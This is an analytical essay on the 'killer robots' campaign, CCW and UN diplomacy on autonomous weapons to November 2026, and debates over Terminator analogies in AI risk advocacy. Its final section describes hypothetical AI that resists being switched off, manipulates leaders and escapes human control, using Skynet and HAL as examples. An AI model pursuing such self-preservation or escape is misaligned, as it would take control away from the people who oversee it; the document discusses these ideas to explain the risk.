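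Tero Karppi, a media scholar, would drop the robot image altogether. In University at Buffalo's *Researchers question if banning of 'killer robots' actually will stop robots from killing* (2016), he argues for breaking the term down into the techniques behind it, such as pattern recognition and predictive modelling. A long chain of operations and calculations precedes the shot, and banning the end product would not affect it. This account of the danger is probably more accurate, and it would cover the decision-support systems that the Campaign leaves outside its treaty. But no state will ban pattern recognition, because it also has ordinary civilian uses such as sorting photographs.

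The older categories were also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Lasers had many legitimate military uses, and in 1995 negotiators disagreed about what to prohibit. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted a ban only on weapons designed to blind permanently, which would not cover accidental injuries, and the United States prevailed. The negotiators drew the clear line themselves, at the end of the process. Diplomats could do the same for autonomous weapons, for example by singling out those that target people, though they would have to classify a much wider range of equipment.

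### How opponents used the films

People who opposed a ban attacked the name from the start. About a week after *Losing Humanity* came out in November 2012, Ackerman, the robotics editor of *IEEE Spectrum*, called "killer robots" an "intentionally deceptive term" in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, arguing that "killer" implies a motive, while a robot only carries out people's instructions. Schmitt (2013), a legal scholar's reply to the same report, opens with Seneca's remark that a sword is never a killer, only a tool in the killer's hands. Both objections are more to "killer" than to "robot".

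Greg McNeal, writing on the *Forbes* website in February 2013, made the most detailed charge of fear-mongering. *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013) reprints much of it. Human Rights Watch had sent supporters an alarming email about killer robots. Tom Malinowski defended it as a fundraising appeal but conceded that some phrases were "obviously imprecise" and that such robots were far from deployment. McNeal replied that the organisation's experts used the same language, citing a video called "Pull the Plug on Killer Robots" and an article in which Steve Goose, the head of its arms division, used it repeatedly. He concluded that the "fear meme" was central to the strategy.

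McNeal had a point. Campaigners sometimes used "killer robots" with officials, although Carpenter found in fieldwork that they kept the term for the public and spoke to officials in legal terms. In April 2016, for example, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic addressed a memorandum titled "Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control" to CCW delegates.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made an argument similar to McNeal's. In a 2012 interview with the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, he described critics who "throw up their arms and cry, 'Frankenstein!'" Carpenter cites the interview in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, and The New American later quoted it. At the Geneva meeting in May 2014, according to Good Authority, Arkin accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer made the same accusation at that meeting with a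 slide that paired a picture of the Terminator with a promise of objectivity.

These attacks are nearly the opposite of the complaint that the imagery makes the weapons look fictional, though the two are often lumped together. Arkin considered autonomous weapons a real prospect and told the *Chronicle* that they would inevitably reach the battlefield. He opposed an outright ban because he thought well-designed weapons could reduce casualties, according to Georgia Tech's *It’s Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations* (2014). In Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), he was "not averse to a ban" but wanted research to continue for the time being.

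The films gave these opponents a chance to look like the calm side of the debate. That may have weakened the Campaign's credibility with officials somewhat, though nobody has shown that it changed a delegation's mind. Bretterblog's *Keep Killer Robots Fiction*, a German account of the 2014 meeting, reports that the diplomats discussed the subject with great interest.

### "Not yet"

The clearest case of an opponent using fiction as a reason to do nothing came in November 2017, at the CCW meeting where *Slaughterbots* premiered. After Russell's presentation, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia came less than nine years later. The film's weapons are tiny quadcopters, so avoiding humanoid robots did not prevent the objection.

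The ambassador's estimate was close to one that campaigners had given. Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners expected autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. Russell could not see why. Colleagues in robotics were saying "18 months, tops", and Britain's defence ministry thought some autonomy was probably achievable already. Campaigners may also have had the wrong machine in mind, since 20 to 30 years would have been a reasonable guess for a robot that could replace an infantryman but a strange one for a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge.

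The campaigners' legal strategy also placed the weapons in the future. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) lists twelve arguments for a "preemptive ban", which implies that the weapons don't exist yet. According to Good Authority, the Campaign warned at the time that the precursors were real but fully autonomous weapons had not arrived. Goose wrote of a "march from science fiction to reality". Days before the first Geneva meeting, Mary Wareham published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

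When opponents said that the weapons did not exist, they were repeating the campaigners' premise. The two sides disagreed about whether that was a reason to act or to wait. Delegations that preferred to wait could say so in ordinary diplomatic language. After the 2014 meeting, an American official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading" and did not mention films.

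The critics can still answer that "not yet" and "only in films" are different claims. People who think a weapon is five years away have reason to set a deadline for action, but they are more likely to joke about it if they think it is fictional. Stills from *The Terminator* could well have led some readers to see the weapons as fictional rather than a few years away. The effect was probably smaller among diplomats, who sat through days of expert briefings.

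### What Rosert and Sauer would change

Rosert and Sauer criticize the label but do not recommend dropping it. They titled a blog post about the article "To ban killer robots, codify human control". Their proposals concern the argument, the demand and the venue.

The Campaign's main argument had been that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. It came from the landmine campaign, where it worked because a mine will never be able to recognise a child. Software might learn to, and Rosert and Sauer warn in their 2019 article that better sensors could make the argument obsolete. The argument also seems to imply that killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable, and it encourages states to settle for restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only on the high seas, where there are few civilians. Russell also came to regard the focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake, but for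 a different reason. His main fear is of cheap weapons that could kill huge numbers of selected people, and greater accuracy would make those weapons worse.

Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. On this view a machine that kills a person treats that person as a data point, whether soldier or civilian, and no technical improvement can fix that. They answer three objections:

- Critics find dignity too vague, but "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague as well, and the laws of war depend on both.
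- The dead are equally dead whoever kills them, but a society in which nobody has to bear the burden of killing may lose its restraint.
- Dignity carries less weight in the CCW, which deals with the laws of war, but it does carry weight in other UN bodies.

They also expect the dignity argument to succeed with the public, because people's reaction to these weapons is visceral, not legal. The label "killer robot" arguably suits this argument better than it suited the old one, because it specifies only that a machine does the killing, which is what the argument objects to.

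Rosert and Sauer would have campaigners demand a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force instead of a ban on a category of weapons, which avoids having to define a killer robot. France and Germany took a similar position on lasers in 1995, seeking to regulate a practice instead of an object, and lost. Rosert and Sauer would stay in the CCW and challenge its consensus rule.

The Campaign had already begun to ask for a positive duty of human control in a 2019 working paper, and its current policy combines prohibitions with regulation. The Campaign changed its demand in roughly the direction Rosert and Sauer wanted and kept "killer robots" in its name.

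## The case that the images made little difference to what states did

The third view is that no name or picture could have altered the consensus rule or made armed forces give up weapons they wanted. Supporters and critics of the "killer robots" label, by contrast, both assume that images could have moved governments one way or the other.

Even Sauer, a critic of the label, gives this view some support in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). He argues that states find it hard to agree on binding rules in the CCW because they need new diplomatic language and are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy during an "arms control winter". The need for new language overlaps with the problem of defining the category, which Rosert and Sauer had connected to the label a year earlier, but the weapons' military value doesn't depend on what campaigners call them.

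### From informal talks to the failure of 2021

On 15 November 2013, less than seven months after the Campaign's public launch, CCW member states agreed to a French proposal to hold talks on autonomous weapons. That is very fast for disarmament diplomacy, and probably the best evidence that the early publicity had some effect on states. But the decision committed them only to four days of informal discussion in May 2014. They held further week-long informal meetings in April 2015 and April 2016.

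States set up the formal group of government experts in December 2016, at the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, and have extended its work ever since, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Review conferences take place about every five years and are the natural occasion for launching negotiations on a new protocol. States cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because several of them had not paid their contributions.

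The group finally met that November. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, written from the meeting for a disarmament newsletter, Acheson (2017) reported that a majority of states already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. By the end of 2019 the experts had instead agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. While they were still working on the list, Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that nothing in it pointed towards a binding instrument, although most states taking part had called for one.

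The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first good opportunity to turn the discussions into negotiations. The United States had already rejected a treaty and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, and Russia and India also opposed new law. The conference agreed to hold ten more days of expert talks in 2022, at which the group would "elaborate" possible measures by consensus.

The experts did later make some progress on substance. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons can attack and how long and how widely they operate, and should not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. A treaty could contain these limits, but the experts could not make them binding. In November 2023 member states gave the experts until the end of 2026 to formulate the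 elements of "an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

### Votes in New York

After the 2021 failure, treaty supporters also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. The Future of Life Institute (2024) lists the November 2023 resolution as the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly.

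| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

States asked for more over time, though the vote totals barely changed. In 2023 they only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 they arranged consultations in New York, and by 2026 they were calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

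The United States switched from voting for the resolutions to voting against them between 2024 and 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The stronger wording may account for part of this, and the previous administration hadn't wanted a treaty either. Its State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating one. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a senior diplomat said in September 2026 that the US position had hardened further over the previous six months. The Campaign had the same name throughout, so the name can't explain the change.

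### The conference of November 2026

The CCW had done little in the meantime. Reaching Critical Will reported that its 2025 annual meeting, held in a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument. The United States and Russia had pushed for late deletions. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who told *The Washington Post* that the process was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Magnus Løvold covers the talks for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and has published the most detailed account of what followed.

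Before the review conference opened on 16 November, governments had three plans to consider:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year.
- Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes this plan.
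- The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

Russia stopped the conference before delegates could discuss any of them. It objected to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak during debates. Its main target was the European Union, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only in a slot at the end of the day, with an assurance that the slot would end if any state complained that a speaker was being political.

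In the week before the conference, Russia made the same demand at two other CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosives left behind after wars. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that both ended without even adopting an agenda. Killer robot imagery plays no part in news coverage of these weapons, but the consensus rule stopped both meetings just as effectively. The United States, another opponent of a treaty, also objected to Russia's conditions, so the treaty's opponents were not acting together.

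The dispute took up the first day of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates then continued the talks informally, without observers, to get around the Russian veto. Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted the faster one.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the next two days. By Thursday evening someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have given the group almost the same task it had just finished. On Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was. This became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday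 morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Both phrases had been removed by half past three.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report in 2028. Negotiators announced the deal at half past four.

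News organisations described the outcome in conflicting ways. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA first headlined its online story *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). About three hours later the page carried the Associated Press headline, in which the same states had made "no firm commitment to rein them in". The Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules had stalled, but also quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" and conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

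The pessimistic headline seems closer to the truth, because the expert group's new task does not oblige Russia or the United States to accept anything they would have refused before. Any state can also block the result in 2028, and the decision doesn't mention a legally binding protocol, which a majority had been asking for until the last night. The optimists do have a point about the wording, since the group had been working on elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument by a set date.

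Every obstacle these accounts describe involved law, procedure or the war in Ukraine. Russia's last objections were to two phrases that would have committed it to a negotiation and to limits on weapons.

### More supporters under the same name

The number of states in favour of a treaty seems to have risen sharply while the coalition kept "killer robots" in its name. The usual count for 2020 was about 30, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument. If the name had made governments treat the subject as fiction, the list would probably have stayed short.

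The two counts, however, measure different things. The 30 states of 2020 had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the 130 support any legally binding instrument, including one that bans some weapons and only regulates others. Acheson reports that most states at the Geneva meetings already supported such an instrument in 2017, and Human Rights Watch reports the same for 2019. A better starting point is the figure of over 80 states in Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration*, from early 2023. Growth from about 80 to 130 in three and a half years is smaller than a fourfold rise, but it still counts against the idea that the name was keeping governments away.

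Much of the growth probably came through regional diplomacy. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference for Latin American and Caribbean states, where the Campaign expected leaders to call for negotiations. The Future of Life Institute's timeline for that year then lists a statement from the Ibero-American Summit in March and a September declaration in which Caribbean states called for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument. In October the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly asked for a treaty by 2026. A government may sign a declaration with its neighbours without having thought much about what campaigners call the weapons.

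The label was also in use before, during and after the rise in support, so it can't explain the timing. It could still have made each of these conferences easier to publicise.

The 130 states counted as supporting a treaty differ widely in what they want. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states weigh many factors they seldom mention in public, which makes the debate falsely look like a choice between negotiating a binding instrument or not. Stop Killer Robots itself counts just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that are ready to start negotiations from the expert group's text. More than 50 others support a treaty in principle but have not said they are ready to begin on that basis.

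### The same governments under two voting rules

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in New York for the CCW to move to negotiations. According to Løvold, the five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. They lost that vote, but three weeks later in Geneva two of them got the word "negotiate" removed.

These two decisions are about as close to a controlled comparison as the diplomatic record offers. They came only a few weeks apart, with the same subject, the same slogan and most of the same governments, and the most important difference between them was the voting rule.

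Another difference was that a General Assembly resolution is not binding, so states risked little by voting for it. The resolution also asked for an "instrument" without specifying that it be binding. Stanciuc cites EU diplomats in *Politico* as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules in Geneva, though none of them had voted against the resolution. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that would not necessarily be a protocol. So some of the 163 votes came from governments that would have been unhappy with the treaty the Campaign wants.

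If the CCW could decide by majority, it would probably have started negotiating a protocol in 2026. The United States and Russia could still have refused to join, because a state is bound only by the treaties it accepts. The consensus rule explains why the conference produced no mandate to negotiate, but explaining why Russia and the United States used the rule requires looking at what they wanted.

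### What the objecting governments say

American officials have given much the same reasons for almost a decade. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. A year later, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* argued that such technology could reduce civilian casualties, which is one of the CCW's purposes. By 2023, according to Breaking Defense, American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it.

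The American working paper of November 2026 develops these arguments. According to Edwards's summary, it argues that there is no basis for new prohibitions because nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. It adds that states could adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them as the technology changed. A treaty would also, in the paper's view, create separate legal regimes, because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it.

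The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), a statement to the expert group, contains the nearest thing to a complaint about science fiction in these documents. In it, the United States asked for work "grounded in reality rather than speculative scenarios". In context, it was asking delegates to discuss how armed forces would actually use autonomous functions, and it referred them to three such uses it had described the year before. The wording may reflect some irritation with talk of robots, but the United States was asking for more discussion of the weapons and took for granted that they were real.

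By 2026 the American case depended on the weapons being real. In its working paper, the United States cites states' existing uses of autonomy in weapons as proof that autonomy can protect civilians, so it can't consistently argue that such weapons are imaginary.

Russia called the subject science fiction when its ambassador objected to *Slaughterbots* in 2017. But it still refused to negotiate after its own experimental drone had killed people in Zaporizhzhia, when that objection no longer applied. This suggests that the objection was an excuse, and that Russia would have found another one if campaigners had used a duller name.

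These governments' actions fit the military explanation even better. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position on the expert group's draft. India and Turkey, like Russia, shared the American view that existing law was enough.

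Official papers are imperfect evidence of motive because they contain only the reasons a government is willing to defend in public. A minister could have given autonomous weapons less time because newspapers illustrated them with film stills, and the ministry would not have said so publicly. But the main opponents spent nine years writing working papers on the subject and then lobbied other capitals over the text, which they would be unlikely to do if they found it silly.

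### How states took landmines and cluster bombs out of the CCW

Campaigners against landmines had real victims to show instead of robots, but they also failed to get a ban in the CCW. In May 1996, after long negotiations, member states only tightened the treaty's rules on mines.

That October, Canada hosted a conference of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. The willing states then negotiated outside the CCW, in what became known as the Ottawa process. They finished in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

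Norway did much the same for cluster munitions. In November 2006 a CCW review conference declined to start negotiations on a ban, and Norway invited interested states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting there committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. States adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

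These cases are probably the best evidence that the consensus rule matters more than the imagery, because the same rule blocked two campaigns with very concrete images. The rule stops a ban when a major military power wants to keep the weapon, but states banned blinding lasers under it when armies had little to lose.

The Campaign counts more than 70 states ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, and the process on cluster munitions began with only 46, so a lack of willing states doesn't explain why the issue has stayed in the CCW. Some campaigners have long wanted to follow the cluster munitions example. Just before the 2026 conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, according to Løvold. But by the end of the conference, no government had started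 one the way Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions.

One reason is that many states want the countries that make the weapons to take part. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States defended the Geneva group by saying that its delegations regularly include military, technical and legal specialists. That argument suits a government that can veto the group's conclusions, but it has some merit. A ban on autonomous drones without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the countries most likely to use them.

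Another reason is that the CCW has never failed clearly enough on autonomous weapons to make states negotiate elsewhere. In 2006 its members refused a mandate to negotiate a ban, which let Norway announce a new process the same week. On autonomous weapons they have reached a compromise each time, even if it was only ten more days of talks. A Brazilian diplomat told *Politico* that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions on the last night of the November 2026 meeting because they feared leaving with nothing. By accepting a mandate until 2028, they also gave up the best opportunity to take the negotiations outside the CCW.

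Political conditions are also worse now for treaties that ban weapons. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all worry about Russia, have withdrawn from the landmine treaty since 2025. And autonomy is harder to ban than mines or cluster bombs, because an army can count and destroy those weapons but can't do the same with a software setting.

### Cheap support and lost years

The growth in support doesn't show whether the "killer robot" label did harm among the few governments with something to lose from a ban, because most of the 130 supporting countries have no advanced autonomous weapons and would give up little. The images could have appealed to most of these supporters while making the subject easier for those few governments to dismiss. The list would then have grown just as it did, and the Campaign would have been no closer to a treaty. Some supporters do have something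 to lose. Pakistan, which has a large army and a nuclear-armed rival next door, has called for a ban since 2013, and in November 2026 its delegation warned that the CCW's credibility depended on the conference's decision.

A more serious objection is that the association with science fiction may have delayed the talks. Some disarmament groups found autonomous weapons too close to science fiction in 2009 and did not take up the subject. If they had, diplomats might have begun to discuss it in 2010 instead of 2014. The first meeting in Geneva took place two months after Russia annexed Crimea. Four years earlier, relations between the United States and Russia had been much better, and armed forces had invested less in autonomy. Even the ban on blinding lasers took nine years, so an earlier start could have mattered.

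Nobody can show that an earlier campaign would have changed what states did. In 2009 there was even less to regulate, and campaigners still working on cluster munitions might have been too busy, whatever the weapons were called. The United States could also have made the same arguments about existing law and the protection of civilians. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, because governments only began explaining their positions in Geneva in 2014, and we can't tell from those statements what a campaign might have achieved before then.

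## Whether AI risk advocates should disown the Terminator

People who warn that advanced AI could escape human control have also argued about whether to disown the Terminator. Unlike the Campaign, they never put robots in their name, and several of their best-known speakers have asked the public to forget the film. A few writers think these speakers should stop asking, because the film gets the danger roughly right. Others mention the Terminator to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

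### The case for disowning the film

The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, gives the clearest version of the objection in its guide *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It cites the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". Articles like that usually come with a picture of an evil-looking robot holding a weapon. The institute jokes that they are rather impressive, because they sum up exactly what AI researchers don't worry about. It says they contain three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

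On this account, it doesn't matter whether a machine is conscious, because only its actions affect anyone else. A driverless car that hits someone does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. A machine can also have a goal without having feelings, at least in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has one.

The institute fears a system that is very good at achieving its goals but has the wrong ones ("misaligned", in the field's jargon). Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as engineers building a hydroelectric dam would destroy an anthill without hating ants.

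The third misconception, about robot bodies, is the most relevant to the press pictures. The institute argues that a superhuman system would need "merely an internet connection", because it could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and pay people to do its bidding without their realising. The institute also sympathises with roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, who feel that tabloids have demonised them.

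If the institute is right, a reader who believes the picture will look for the wrong warning signs. They may be reassured that robots are still clumsy, even though the danger comes from software. They may also wait for a system to seem angry or self-aware, but it could be dangerous without seeming either.

Complaints about the press go back at least to 2015, when Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* attacked "willfully ignorant journalists" at length. It criticized CNET and the BBC, whose stories about an open letter on AI quoted none of the researchers behind it. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, told the podcaster Sam Harris that everyone was annoyed with journalists who "insist on putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article".

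The journalist Kelsey Piper was more worried about credibility. On the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, Piper said that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk, because people who think of robots that hate humanity and a lone time traveller will naturally find the idea ridiculous.

### The case for accepting it

Piper's answer annoyed a pseudonymous blogger, skluug (2022), whose post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* quotes both Piper and Yudkowsky to disagree with them. skluug begins the post, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, by disclaiming any relevant expertise. The argument rests on only two claims, that people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. skluug thinks these claims make a good film for the same reason they make a plausible danger, and so would start from the film the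 listener already knows.

Denying the resemblance can also confuse people. An advocate who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines killing everyone, leaves listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. skluug suspects that advocates deny the resemblance because they know people find the film silly and don't want to look silly themselves, and that the film's details have little to do with it.

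The post calls this reasoning "fundamentally dishonest", though not deliberately so, and the writer has since called that charge too idealistic. The charge does seem too strong, because whether AI risk is "like" *The Terminator* depends on which part of the film the listener has in mind, and someone with ten seconds to answer has to guess.

To show that films can help, skluug borrows an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects from space hitting the Earth, drew wide attention at about the time that American efforts to track asteroids were winning support from both parties. But a comet's recent collision with Jupiter had also been in the news, so the films don't account for all of that support. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

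A month later, Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on *The Weeds*, took up the argument in his newsletter, Slow Boring, in *The case for Terminator analogies* (Yglesias, 2022). He thinks most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger in a leather jacket, while the part relevant to AI risk happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. He scripts a conversation in which a new acquaintance asks an AI safety researcher whether the work is "like the Terminator". The researcher answers "Basically!" and immediately adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns.

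That is much closer to Piper's position than the titles suggest. Both would explain within a sentence or two that the concern isn't about robots, but they differ over whether to begin the answer with yes or no.

Yglesias also makes a weaker argument, based on a BBC article in which AI researchers blamed films like *The Terminator* for misplaced fears, much as *Jaws* had distorted people's opinions of sharks. He reasons that if complacent researchers find the films annoying, worried researchers should embrace them. But the *Jaws* comparison counts against him, because that film made people afraid of the wrong thing. Yglesias concedes that he isn't sure public awareness of the problem matters much.

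### The films, feature by feature

The two camps often seem to be talking about different films. Most of *The Terminator* (1984) is about an android that travels back in time to kill Sarah Connor, the mother of a future resistance leader. The audience learns about Skynet from a few lines of dialogue. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds dates and a slightly different explanation, and in the third film, destroying Skynet's origins turns out to have only postponed it. The table compares the main features of the plot with the arguments of people worried about AI.

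| In the films | In arguments about AI risk | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and removes people from the decisions | People may hand important systems to AI because it works well, and then be unable to take them back | Yes |
| Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and turns on people within a month | Some expect one system to become dangerous very quickly, others expect many systems to gain influence over a longer period | Partly |
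| Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning | A system's actions matter, whether or not it is conscious | No |
| The operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back | A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off | Yes |
| Skynet fires missiles at Russia so that Russia will fire back at America | A system could get people to do what it can't do itself | Yes |
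| Humanlike machines hunt the survivors | A system needs access to computers, not a body | No |
| Human fighters have a reasonable chance against the machines | A much more intelligent opponent would not allow a fair fight | No |
| The resistance reprograms an android so that it protects a child | Giving a very capable system the right goals is the hard, unsolved part | No |
| Blowing up the research only delays Skynet | If one company or country stops, its rivals will carry on | Yes |
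| An assassin travels back in time | Nobody argues this | No |

The people disowning the film have mostly misremembered Skynet's motive. Piper and Harris both objected to the idea of machines that spontaneously hate humanity, but no character in the first two films gives hatred as Skynet's reason for attacking. In the first, a resistance fighter explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet attacks after its operators try to turn it off.

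AI researchers call this kind of reasoning "instrumental convergence". Systems with quite different goals would benefit from some of the same steps, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and removing anyone who might interfere. The HAL 9000 computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* attacks its crew for the same reason, after they discuss shutting it down. skluug suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine does make a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

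The two films' explanations correspond to different worries. In the first, Skynet's job is to deal with threats, and it classifies everyone as a threat, which is roughly what researchers fear from a badly specified goal. In the second, the operators notice that something is wrong but act too late. Yglesias sensibly concludes from this version that people need to think about the design of a dangerous system before they build it.

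Skynet's self-awareness is a real mismatch with the concerns of AI risk advocates, although the plot barely depends on it. Skynet would have had the same reason to resist its operators even if it felt nothing. But the scene could lead viewers to wait for a moment of awakening, and Muir criticized the films on the grounds that the real change is gradual.

For people who expect a system much more capable than Skynet, the right objection to the film may be that it is too optimistic. Its machines never do anything particularly clever, probably because the story needs the humans to have a chance. skluug proposes that anyone who believes in superintelligence should call the danger "worse than Terminator" instead of denying the resemblance.

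People who accept the comparison are right about most of the film's backstory, including the motive, which matters most, but those who reject it are right about nearly everything on the screen. The accurate parts come in a few lines of dialogue, while the inaccurate parts take up most of the running time, so an editor looking for a still will find the android. Accepting the comparison in conversation is therefore quite different from accepting the picture at the top of an article, because in conversation an advocate can explain which part of the film is relevant.

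After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, some people called the day "Skynet Day". They evidently had no trouble applying the Terminator's backstory to software, without the android. In their report, Kellman and Bahr compared the event to HAL reading the astronauts' lips and to the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door, but they told readers that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". This is only one article about one event, but it is roughly the mixture that Yglesias recommends, and its readers learned what had happened.

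James Cameron, who directed the first two Terminator films, sounds more like a weapons campaigner than an AI risk researcher. In a 2023 television interview that Kellman and Bahr quote, he named "the weaponisation of AI" as the biggest danger.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal of AI risk as science fiction came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to the blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), Ng allowed that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", but said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil, for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He used a shorter version at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, which Higginbotham (2016) covered in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your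 Job*.

Ng gave his reasons in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He saw no clear path to a sentient AI and thought one might take hundreds or thousands of years. He also thought that talk of evil robots was covering up the loss of jobs to automation. In an interview with The Ringer (2017), he called jobs "a real problem", unlike "evil AI killer robots or Terminator or whatever".

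Ng was responding to the film's version of the risk. If consciousness is irrelevant to the danger, as the Future of Life Institute argues, then the lack of a path to sentience is no reassurance, because a capable system with the wrong goal would be just as dangerous without being sentient. This is probably the best example of the harm Piper had in mind, because a leading researcher publicly rejected a version of the worry that its more careful proponents did not hold.

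But the disagreement was about more than the film, and a better picture in the newspapers would not have changed Ng's forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. The Future of Life Institute points out that he does care about AI safety, and that anyone who knew only the Mars quotation would misunderstand him. In its view, he gave priority to nearer problems because he expected advanced AI to take longer.

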